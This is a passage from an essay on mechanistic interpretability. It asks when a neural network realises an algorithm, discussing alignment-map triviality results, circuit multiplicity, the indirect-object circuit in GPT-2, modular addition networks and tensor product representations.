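This requirement rules out the tea, but it isn't enough. Chalmers pointed out in 1996 that an object containing a reliable clock and a dial meets the requirement for any automaton that has no inputs and whose states have no parts. A similar problem arises for automata with inputs if the object records those inputs. Suppose someone writes each digit in a notebook as it arrives, and we label every possible list of digits "even" or "odd" by counting its 1s. If the second digit had been 0, the notebook would have contained 1, 0, 0, 1, which we have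 labelled "even". The labels give the right answer for every such counterfactual, but the notebook only stores digits, and we did the counting when we assigned the labels.

Causal abstraction also requires that different variables of the algorithm correspond to different parts of the system, and that the system respond correctly when we change one part and leave the others alone. We might expect every notebook to fail this test.

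### Any network and any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this expectation is wrong if we allow every possible translation. They call a translation of a network's states an alignment map. Their theorem applies to any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
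2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different hidden states.
3. For each layer and each possible output, some state of the layer makes the network give that output without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network already gives the right answers on the task.

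Under these assumptions, there is always a reversible alignment map under which every interchange intervention on the network matches the algorithm. Although some of the assumptions can fail, Sutter and colleagues think they are reasonable in practice. For example, they prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly loses no information if it computes with exact rather than rounded numbers.

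The same-or-different task shows how the trick works. It applies to any network that gets all sixteen inputs right and whose hidden layer is in a different state for each of them. (The hand-written ReLU network from the previous section doesn't qualify, because it discards the difference between two 0s and two 1s.) We can number the inputs in binary order, from 1 for (0, 0, 0, 0) to 16 for (1, 1, 1, 1), and choose an alignment map that gives the hidden state for input *n* the new coordinates (*n*, *n*). Each coordinate now identifies the whole input, so we can use a table to look up *B*₁ from the first coordinate and *B*₂ from the second.

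An interchange intervention replaces one coordinate with its value for a different input. Suppose the network runs on (1, 1, 1, 1), which is number 16, and we replace the first coordinate with its value for (1, 0, 1, 1), which is number 12. The result is (12, 16). No input produces this pair, so we can still choose which hidden state it stands for. According to the circuit, *B*₁ is now 0 and *B*₂ is still 1, so the answer should be no, and we pick a hidden state from which the network answers no. If we do this for all 240 mixed pairs, using a new hidden state each time, every intervention gives the right answer.

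The full proof repeats this layer by layer and allows infinitely many inputs. Unused hidden states always remain, because the inputs and the interventions based on them use only countably many, while uncountably many lead to each answer.

As with the notebook, the computation is in the labels. With inputs of 0 and 1, we can also solve the task by comparing the first input with the third and the second with the fourth. We would only have to change the table to map the same network onto that algorithm.

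### Maps that learn the task

A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone would find one by accident, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of alignment map. The simplest used the network's units as they are. The second was linear, like the rotations Geiger, Wu and colleagues used. The third was a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of hidden states without losing information.

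They first used a small network with three hidden layers, trained on the same-or-different task with each object given as four numbers. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair matched the early layers much better than the third, which could mean that the network computes the two comparisons early and then merges them. With non-linear maps, the match was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the comparisons happen. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% in the first layer.

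They also tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time or in the opposite order. Only the two larger sizes learned the task. Yet they could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random.

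These random models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, because they can't do the task. For the same reason, they don't realise the algorithm on Geiger and colleagues' definition, which also requires the network to give the right answer when nobody intervenes. The experiment therefore shows that the usual test can give a perfect score when the network doesn't realise the algorithm, presumably because the map itself has learned to solve the task.

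Two further results suggest how to tell such maps from better ones. First, simpler maps became enough as the largest model learned the task. An eight-layer map gave an almost perfect match at every stage of training, one- and two-layer maps did so only later, and a linear map came close only for the fully trained model. Second, when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. The maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would not have exposed the problem.

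Sutter and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network encodes in some other way, but if we allow all maps, a match becomes uninformative. Researchers have no agreed principle for choosing a point in between.

### Every explanation of a very small network

Complicated maps aren't the only source of surplus explanations. Consider a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

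$$u=a+b,\qquad v=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+2b-1),\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(3u-2v)$$

| Inputs *a*, *b* | *u* | *v* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A natural algorithm outputs 1 if "*a* OR *b*" is true and "*a* AND *b*" is false. We can say that *u* stands for OR, because it is positive when at least one input is 1, and that *v* stands for AND, because it is above 1 only when both inputs are 1. The opposite reading also fits all four inputs. We can equally say that *v* stands for OR, because it too is positive when at least one input is 1, and that *u* stands for AND.

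We can decide between the two readings by intervening on the network. Run it on (0, 0) and set *v* to 1, its value on (0, 1). If *v* stood for OR, the output should now be 1. But 3*u* − 2*v* is −2, so the output stays at 0, as the first reading predicts. If we count any positive output as 1, the first reading predicts the correct output for all nine combinations of values that *u* and *v* can take. Interventions can therefore rule out some surplus explanations, and the remaining question is how many they leave.

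*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* answers this question for small networks by exhaustive search. In the main example, the network computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. For each circuit, they then listed every assignment of logic gates to units that fitted the units' activations on real inputs. There were 535.8 such interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. This is an undercount, because they didn't consider gates spread over several units or count swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a new interpretation.

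The researchers also tried the opposite order, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that pass every interchange intervention. They tested only two of the 56 formulas for XOR that their method allowed. These two had 159 perfect mappings, even after the researchers removed mappings that merely covered fewer activations than another one.

In further networks trained on simple logic gates, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two units to five, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

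Researchers can't repeat this search on large networks, but they searched part of a bigger one that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. So if the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

The search found that one algorithm may fit several places in a network, and that several algorithms may fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats both as conflicts between explanations, but the first is often less serious. If a layer passes a value on to the next, two people who locate the value in different layers needn't disagree about anything. But if one says the network computes OR and AND and the other says it computes two quite different gates, they disagree about how it works. Both situations arose in the XOR network, where each of the two algorithms had perfect mappings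 in more than one place.

### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest way to exclude spurious mappings is to allow only linear maps, and the proof by Sutter and colleagues doesn't work under that restriction. The restriction also makes sense because units take weighted sums, so the next layer can directly use a variable that lies along a direction in activation space. If we need a ten-layer map to find a variable, the map, rather than the network, may be computing it. Geiger and colleagues regard linear decoding as a reasonable rule of thumb, and they list studies that use linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall in language models.

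Those studies looked only for linear structure, so they show that linear maps are often enough, but not that they always are. In the experiments with names, the linear map's score also followed the model's progress most closely. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe the linear picture, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that linear maps can learn part of a task too.

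There are also networks for which the restriction seems wrong. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Róbert Csordás and others, who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found what they call "onion" representations. The direction of a vector gives the symbol, and its order of magnitude gives the position. In a simplified version, A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and the three positions multiply a symbol's vector by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The list A B A is then

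$$1\,(1,0)+0.1\,(0,1)+0.01\,(1,0)=(1.01,\ 0.1)$$

Anyone who knows the code can read the list off the decimal places. But changing A to B in the first position moves the vector by (−1, 1), and the same change in the third position moves it by (−0.01, 0.01). Both changes lie on the same line, so no rotation can give each position its own direction. If we allowed only linear maps, we would have to deny that this network stores each symbol with its position, although it does.

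It isn't clear how common such cases are. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a model trained on the board game Othello represents the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear representation by asking which pieces belong to the player to move, instead of which are black. The first result therefore depended partly on the choice of variables. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model.

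The restriction also wouldn't rule out any of the 159 perfect mappings found for the XOR network, because the search for them used the units as they are, which is the simplest linear map.

### Accepting the result

Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality arguments. They consider restricting translations to natural ones, or to those that fit an independent theory of what a system represents. But they point out that such a restriction would need a basis other than their own view of causal explanation, because even the strangest alignment map gives us the control that this view requires. With such a map, we know which states to set to make the network behave as the algorithm does, and we can change one variable without disturbing the others. They suggest reading the proof as a recipe for building such controls.

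So they keep the permissive definition but say that not every true claim about realisation explains much. Usually we want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. Suppose a child has learned the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, we can expect her to manage with arrows that point up or down, but only if she takes in the arrows in a way that engages the same process. An algorithm we can find in her head only through a contrived mapping gives us no reason to think she will manage with the arrows.

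The poor results on unfamiliar names fit this answer well. Geiger and colleagues also mention that Sutter and colleagues found the maps strikingly hard to learn, even with reversible networks. But this seems true of only one of the three algorithms tested on the same-or-different task, the one that copies the first object and then computes the answer. Accuracy for that algorithm stayed at around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the information does seem to be present in the hidden states. Non-linear maps worked very well for the other two algorithms.

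A spurious map also gives no more control over the network than a list of hidden states that lead to "yes" and "no", which doesn't mention *B*₁ or *B*₂. To build the map for our sixteen inputs, we had to look up the circuit's answer for each mixed pair and then find a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. The variables therefore describe how we chose the hidden states, and the map relies only on the network being able to give either answer.

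If we accept this answer, we must reject the strongest version of the view in the previous section. A faithful mapping may still be enough for realisation, but it explains the computation only if it meets some further condition. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about explanations that have to cover new behaviour. They expect the right condition to depend on the kind of system and the task, and they don't offer a general one.

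### Comparing networks instead of choosing a mapping

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead examines whether two networks work in the same way, without first specifying what that way is. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

To apply this, the researchers make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the behaviour in question. They then compare hidden representations. If a network's own variants are always closer to it than the other network is, the two get a score of 0. If the variants are closer only about half the time, one can't tell the networks apart this way, and the score is close to 1.

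They tested the method on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same solution got high scores. Networks with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with networks that used counting. In language models completing sentences that contain two names, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, although a few pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected.

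These results are encouraging, and the method doesn't require anyone to think of the right algorithm first. But maps still need to be restricted. The measure of similarity is linear, so two networks that do the same thing in differently curved codes could look unrelated. The variants also depend on knowing which components matter, and the XOR network had 85 different circuits that could each be identified as the part that matters.

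The principle itself depends on what we count as fitting an interpretation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that if we allowed every alignment map, any network that met the theorem's assumptions and solved the task would fit both a sorting algorithm and a counting algorithm. The same networks would then fit both interpretations, so the two would count as equivalent. The comparison can therefore distinguish sorting from counting only because it already excludes most maps.

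### Whether knowing why would exclude the spurious maps

Someone who thinks that the realisation itself needs explaining can't exclude spurious maps merely by asking for a proof that they work. As we said above, the spurious map for our sixteen inputs works because we chose a suitable hidden state for every mixed pair. The proof by Sutter and colleagues shows rigorously why such maps pass every test.

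But the proof assumes that the network already gives the right answers, so it can't explain why the network does. The argument about distances in the hand-written network derives the right answers from the weights. If an account of the realisation has to explain a capacity, it mustn't assume that capacity. This requirement excludes maps built in the way the theorem describes, without requiring maps to be linear. It also allows the onion code, because we can say exactly how the decimal places store an ordered list.

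But a determined opponent can get round it by writing out the spurious map as a table for all sixteen inputs and calculating from the weights what the network does in each case. This would be slow, but it would derive every answer without assuming that any of them was right. To reject such an account, we have to require that it be much shorter than a list of cases, or that it hold for cases nobody has listed. If there are three shapes instead of two values, the number of mixed pairs rises from 240 to 6,480, while the argument about distances stays the same length.

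So this view needs a prior restriction too, but on accounts rather than on maps. That seems an improvement, because we don't have to guess in advance what form a network's representations will take. It is still incomplete, because nobody has said how short an account must be, and a large network may not have a short one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* raises a related doubt about preferring the simplest explanation, since one extra unit seems a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different algorithm.

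Even a short, general account may not be the only one. We can describe the toy reverser as only reversing lists or as also mirroring each letter's position in the alphabet, depending on how we number the output letters. Both descriptions follow from the same six equations in a few lines of algebra, so the algebra is no reason to prefer either.

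## What explanations of trained networks have shown about realisation

The hand-written network for the same-or-different task was easy to explain because someone had chosen its weights with the algorithm in mind. Nobody chooses the weights of a trained network, but researchers have still explained a few such networks in detail. We can ask whether each explanation shows only that certain components interact, also that they realise an algorithm, or even why they realise it.

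### A circuit that finishes a sentence

In a task called indirect object identification, a model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, here "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

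A simple algorithm for the task is to find the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which do most of the work. (Researchers say that a head attends to the positions it brings information from.)

| Heads | Where they attend | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Where the first "John" is, which marks the name as a repeat |
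| S-inhibition heads | From the end of the sentence to the second "John" | A signal that lowers attention to "John" |
| Name mover heads | From the end to the earlier names, mostly "Mary" | The name itself, which raises its score as the next word |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with an intervention they call path patching. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced a head's direct contribution to the output with its value for a sentence containing three unrelated names, leaving the head's other effects unchanged. Three heads, the name movers, clearly raised the score of the right name over the wrong one. They then looked for the heads that influence those three, and so on back towards the input. To check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five candidates more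 than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole by replacing everything outside it with average activations. The circuit kept 87% of the gap between the scores of the two names. Every head in it made some difference, though a few changed the gap by only about 1%. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should then perform equally badly. This held for randomly chosen heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found some whose removal made the circuit's gap differ from the model's by almost as much as the original gap.

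Removing all three name movers reduced the gap by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these backup heads, some of which do something quite different when the name movers are present.

So the evidence that these components interact is strong, though the list of components is probably incomplete. The evidence for the algorithm is more mixed. If the model relies on repetition, it should do worse when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. With the extra "Mary", the model scored "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra "John" in place of the extra "Mary" had no such effect. This is a good test of duplicate detection. But the simple algorithm would drop both names and have nothing left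 to output, whereas the model still usually favours "Mary". Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, also note that the circuit breaks when the syntax changes slightly. (It remains a common reference point. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines GPT-2 small on the same task partly because researchers know so much about the circuit.)

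The researchers describe these heads by what they do, as with the curve detectors in InceptionV1, so we can easily see why the heads together realise the algorithm. Dropping a name from the list amounts to attending to it less. If one head copies whatever it attends to and others lower its attention to "John", the model outputs "Mary".

The account stops at that level. Wang and colleagues didn't check whether the weights of the duplicate token heads make them compare one word with another, and they didn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left out the MLPs, the layers of ordinary units that alternate with the attention layers. The model could still do the task when almost any one of these layers was removed, but not when all of those after the first were removed.

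### Adding on a clock

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained a much smaller network, a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Clocks work this way, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), Nanda's team found a human-readable algorithm in which the network represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle.

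On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Two identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The cosine and sine of 270° are 0 and −1, and those of 150° are about −0.87 and 0.5. The identities therefore give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which are those of 60°, the angle for 2. The network doesn't have to subtract 12, because angles repeat after a full turn.

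To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate *c* by how close its angle is to the combined one:

$$\text{score}(c)\propto\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

Here *k* sets the size of one step around the circle. On our clock, 2 scores 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. On larger clocks, the neighbours' scores are much closer to 1. Yip and colleagues worked with remainders after division by 59, where one step is 6.1° and a neighbour would score 0.994. The networks separate the right answer from its neighbours more clearly by using several step sizes at once. Their main network used steps of 12, 18, 21 and 22 times 6.1°. An answer that is wrong by one then scores 0.29, −0.34, −0.62 and −0.70, while the right answer scores 1 each time.

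This shows which algorithm the network uses and why that algorithm adds. Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the middle layer of ReLU units and what comes out, but not how the units turn the inputs into the outputs. The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply cosines and sines, which a ReLU unit cannot do directly. They explain why multiplying these quantities amounts to adding on a clock, but not why the ReLU layer's computation amounts to multiplying them.

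### How a ReLU layer doubles an angle

Yip and colleagues answered a question of this kind for a slightly different network, in which attention is fixed and averages the representations of the two numbers. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had found in 2023 that such networks use a different algorithm, which they called "pizza" to distinguish it from Nanda's "clock".

For 9 and 5, the average of the two points on the circle is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at an angle of 210°, halfway between 270° and 150°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. So the ReLU layer has to double an angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that it does by running the layer on all 3,481 possible pairs of remainders after division by 59, but nobody had explained how the layer does it.

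Yip and colleagues found that each unit's weights make it respond most strongly to one direction, φ, and push the output in another, almost exactly 2φ. The units' values of φ are spread fairly evenly around the circle. When the average points in direction *s*, a unit's activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(*s* − φ)), so only units with φ within 90° of *s* are active.

To see what this achieves, take just five evenly spaced units and let *s* be 210°:

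| Unit's direction φ | Distance from 210° | Activation | Direction of push, 2φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 150° | 0 | 0° |
| 72° | 138° | 0 | 144° |
| 144° | 66° | 0.41 | 288° |
| 216° | 6° | 0.99 | 72° |
| 288° | 78° | 0.21 | 216° |

The three pushes add up to a vector that points at about 59°, very close to the 60° we want.

With infinitely many evenly spread units, the sum would become an integral, and the answer would be exact. If *t* is the angle of a candidate answer, its score would be

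$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(s-\varphi))\cos(2\varphi-t)\,d\varphi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(2s-t)$$

which is highest when *t* is 2*s*. The reason is symmetry. For every unit whose direction is an angle θ to one side of *s*, there is another at θ to the other side with the same activation. One pushes the output 2θ to the left of 2*s* and the other 2θ to the right, so their sideways pushes cancel. What remains lies along 2*s*, and its total is

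$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos2\theta\,d\theta=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

This is positive, so the output points towards 2*s*. The trained network has 512 units, divided among its four step sizes. Yip and colleagues describe each unit as computing the area of one rectangle under a curve, which is the usual way to approximate an integral by hand.

### What the second account adds

This is the clearest case so far in which researchers knew that a layer of a trained network realises a computation before they knew why. Checking all the inputs had left no doubt that the layer doubles angles. The integral shows that it does so because the units' contributions cancel except in the right direction.

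"Responds to φ and pushes towards 2φ" is a good description of each unit, but whether the layer doubles angles depends on how the pushes add up. Suppose the layer had four evenly spaced units instead of five. They would respond to 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and push towards 0°, 180°, 0° and 180°. Each would follow the same rule, yet together they could only push along one line, so the output could never point at 60°. A mechanist who knows the pattern in the weights therefore still has to add up the pushes to explain how the layer doubles angles.

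Yip and colleagues also checked how well the integral describes the network. For its four step sizes, the network's sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. From the weights alone, they could guarantee upper bounds on the error of 48% to 70%, depending on the step size. These bounds are far looser than the measured errors because they couldn't efficiently account for how crowded stretches of the circle make up for sparse ones nearby. They take this as a sign that they don't yet fully understand the integration.

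In 100 of the study's 151 trained networks, every unit used the same step size for its input and output, and 82% of the step sizes in those 100 networks had measured errors below 10%. The units were spread evenly, by the study's measure, in only 54 of the 100. So the explanation applies to many of these networks, but not all.

The pizza algorithm also works poorly for numbers that are opposite or nearly opposite each other on the clock. Averaging opposite numbers, such as 9 and 3, gives the centre of the circle, which has no direction to double, and nearly opposite numbers give almost flat scores. Yet the trained network's scores fit the clock formula, which does not have this weakness, better than the pizza formula. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker signal in the same units, at twice their main step size, which favours the right answer exactly when the two numbers are nearly opposite.

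This shows what an explanation of how a layer multiplies can look like, and that the reason may involve mathematics, such as integrals, that isn't part of the high-level algorithm for adding on a clock. It doesn't explain how the layer in Nanda and colleagues' own network multiplies, because that network doesn't average its inputs first.

### Putting a formula in place of a network's vectors

McCoy and colleagues used a method called DISCOVER to replace the encoder of their letter reverser with a formula. The method starts with a guess about what a network's vectors represent, such as each letter together with its position. It then builds a tensor product representation for each input, adjusting the letter vectors, the position vectors and a final transformation to match the network's own vectors as closely as possible. Finally, it feeds these substitutes to the rest of the network to test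 whether the output is still correct.

The method never adjusts the substitutes to improve the output. This matters because a flexible alignment map can score perfectly by learning the task itself, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues found. The formula is also quite rigid. If it encodes letters by their position from the left, then for any letters

$$E(\text{Q M Z})-E(\text{Q S})+E(\text{V S})=E(\text{V M Z})$$

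where *E* is the vector for a list. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists would violate this.

For the letter reverser, McCoy and colleagues compared five kinds of role:

| Kind of role | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | Second | 6 | Poor |
| From the right | Third from last | 6 | Nearly as good as both ends |
| From both ends | One letter before it, two after | 21 | At least 99.98% correct |
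| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 729 | Worse than both ends |
| No position | Present | 1 | Poor |

The failures are useful controls. Roles based on neighbours have far more adjustable numbers than roles based on position from both ends, yet they do worse, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the success. Counting positions from the left gives as many roles as counting from the right, but only counting from the right suits a network that has to output the last letter first.

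McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. With roles based on both ends, average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the twelfth. When they trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original positions don't matter, a formula without positions also worked well.

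### From letters to language models

McCoy and colleagues next studied seven language models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b, all small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In every layer, these models produce a vector for each word or punctuation mark rather than one for the whole sentence. The researchers guessed that the full stop's vector would represent the whole sentence, because the full stop is the first point at which the whole sentence is available.

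To test the guess, they trained separate networks to reconstruct the preceding sentence or list from the full stop's vector. The reconstruction was always perfect for sentences like "The spy helped the poet". Accuracy was usually above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and usually above 50% for complex sentences, where one wrong word counted as a failure. They then gave the same networks DISCOVER's substitutes. With suitable roles, these worked about as well as the real vectors, and better for complex sentences.

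This shows that the vectors hold the words together with their positions. But new networks read the vectors, so it doesn't show that the language models use this information. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding experiment with one of the seven, GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it problems in arithmetic and logic, short pieces of code, and sentences to turn into questions, the passive or the present tense. Then they replaced its vectors for the problem in every layer, except those for wording that was the same each time, and let the model answer from the substitutes.

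The best results came from roles specific to each task, such as "adjective of the direct object" or "second letter in the list called x", and from assuming that each word's vector also encodes all the words before it. With these roles, GPT-OSS stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task. (That accuracy was 76% for logic and at least 94% for the rest.)

### Editing one part at a time

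Replacing all the vectors at once doesn't show whether the model treats the parts separately. But a tensor product representation is a sum, so we can subtract the term for one word in its role and add another. McCoy and colleagues made such edits to GPT-OSS's own vectors. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, for example, they subtracted the term for 3 and added one for 8 in the same place, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time.

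They could also change a word's role without changing the word itself. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model then behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, this worked for 98% of adjectives, 95.8% of relative clauses and 89.2% of prepositional phrases. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

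Two further facts make it harder to dismiss these edits as changes to word order. Unlike some transformers, GPT-OSS doesn't add a separate vector for each position to its input, so the edits had no built-in position label to change. In two of the language tasks, edits that followed the grammar of the sentence succeeded, while edits that followed only its word order mostly failed.

A last experiment tested whether a network represents words and roles separately or instead has an unrelated vector for each combination, such as "C in third place". The researchers left some combinations out when fitting the formula and then tested it on lists that contained them. If a six-letter list has three such combinations and their vectors are unrelated to any others, the best one can do is place the three letters at random, which succeeds one time in six. DISCOVER did clearly better than this in almost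 every case. The exceptions were an ordinary transformer that took letters from alternate ends and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

The networks had been trained on these combinations, so the experiment shows that they encode familiar combinations in a regular way, but it doesn't show that they can handle new ones. McCoy and colleagues note that many studies have found that networks handle new combinations poorly, and suggest that a network may form regular representations only for the combinations it has learned.

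### Representations and the operations on them

These experiments give a good answer to part of the question about realisation. They establish that a network's vectors contain an ordered structure and that the rest of the network responds to the parts of that structure. The algebra of tensor product representations explains why a sum of this form can hold such a structure. But finding the structure doesn't identify the algorithm, because the same encoding of a list could be used to copy, reverse or sort it.

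DISCOVER explains little about how a network builds the encoding, because the researchers do part of that work themselves. To produce the substitute vectors for "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they use a parsing procedure that has already assigned "polite" to the object. GPT-OSS has to infer this from the words, and the formula replaces that process without describing it.

The success of these substitutions also shows little about how the network then uses the vectors. In arithmetic, each substitute vector is a sum of terms for single symbols in their positions, with no term for an intermediate result such as 3 × −4. Since GPT-OSS still usually gets the right answer, it presumably does the multiplication when it uses these vectors. Similarly, the letter reverser's success does not show that its decoder extracts the letters by unbinding.

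Editing the vectors at a word's own position in GPT-OSS was usually enough to change it to another word, but changing its role required editing the vectors of other words too. The model seems to keep a word's identity mostly at one position but to spread its grammatical relations over many. An account of the operations would have to explain how the model collects and uses these relations.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. A formula with richer roles can reproduce one with simpler roles, so a good fit doesn't mean that the network distinguishes every role in the formula. Several other proposals for encoding structures in vectors are special cases of the same formula, and DISCOVER can't tell them apart. Researchers must also guess the roles in advance.

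DISCOVER's explanation of the letter reverser has roughly the same gap as Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition. They could describe the numbers going into the ReLU layer and those coming out, but not what the layer did in between. The comparison slightly overstates what DISCOVER achieved, since Nanda and colleagues had also identified the algorithm.

### When a network only nearly matches

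None of these explanations fits its network exactly. The circuit for indirect objects keeps 87% of the gap between the two names, the integral is off by a few per cent, and about one in ten edits to GPT-OSS fails. We might therefore doubt whether any of these networks realises the algorithm or structure that researchers ascribe to it.

A network can compute a function exactly through a process that is only approximate. The networks of Yip and colleagues approximate an integral, yet they perform modular addition correctly for every pair of numbers. The highest score determines the answer, and small errors in the scores don't change which score is highest.

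Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, a network strictly realises an algorithm only if the algorithm matches it perfectly. By this standard, the pizza network realises a particular weighted sum over its units, not an integral. But the sum on its own is just a long list of numbers, and we understand why it doubles angles by seeing that it approximates the integral.

Here a less accurate description seems to explain more. Geiger and colleagues note that their theory extends to approximate matches, and they regard when an approximation explains better as a familiar question in the philosophy of science. They need to prefer a less accurate description in some cases anyway if a network is to misrepresent anything. Suppose GPT-OSS answers as if "polite" described the economists when it actually describes the tourists. We can call this a mistake about the adjective only if we prefer a tidy grammatical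 structure to an exact description of the vectors, under which nothing went wrong.

McCoy and colleagues adopt limitivism, a position that Smolensky proposed and named in 1988. It holds that neural networks approach symbol systems in some limit, perhaps of size, training or numerical precision, but realise them only approximately in practice. This position lies between the view that networks make symbols unnecessary and the view that a successful network must simply be a symbol system in another medium. They cite the 90.3% success rate as evidence, since a true symbol system would follow every edit.

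The success rate is weak evidence for this, because a failed edit may mean that the network isn't quite symbolic or that the researchers chose slightly wrong roles. The full stops provide better evidence. For complex sentences, the reconstruction network was right 71% of the time with vectors from a middle layer of GPT-OSS, but 96% of the time with DISCOVER's substitutes, although it had been trained only on the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors contain a noisy version of a regular structure, which the substitutes realise cleanly. That is plausible, but DISCOVER builds its substitutes from the sentence itself, so it also restores anything the real vector has lost. The comparison shows that the reconstruction network relies on the regular pattern, but not whether the departures from it are noise or do something useful for the language model.

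Griffiths and colleagues, including McCoy, make a more cautious claim. They point out that neural networks now produce much of the behaviour that people once took as proof of symbols in the mind, such as combining familiar words in new sentences, so we can't tell from this behaviour whether there are symbols inside. In Marr's terms, they think a symbolic system may be the right description at the computational level, which specifies the problem and its ideal solution. At the algorithmic level, that system may be "extremely well-approximated (but not perfectly reproduced)" by something more like a neural network. They don't rule out that networks might implement symbols, but they expect the truth to lie somewhere in between, and they say that settling the matter requires a better understanding of when one system counts as implementing another.

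DISCOVER provides some of the evidence they ask for, since it examines the inside of the network as well as its behaviour. But a success rate alone can't settle whether a near match counts as realisation. It helps more to know where the match fails and why. For the hand-written same-or-different network, we could work out from the weights which inputs it gets wrong. The pizza algorithm gives weak scores for numbers that are nearly opposite because of the averaging. For GPT-OSS, we have a success rate for each kind of edit, but no account of its operations that would let us predict which edits should fail.

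## Whether an unexplained realisation costs prediction or control

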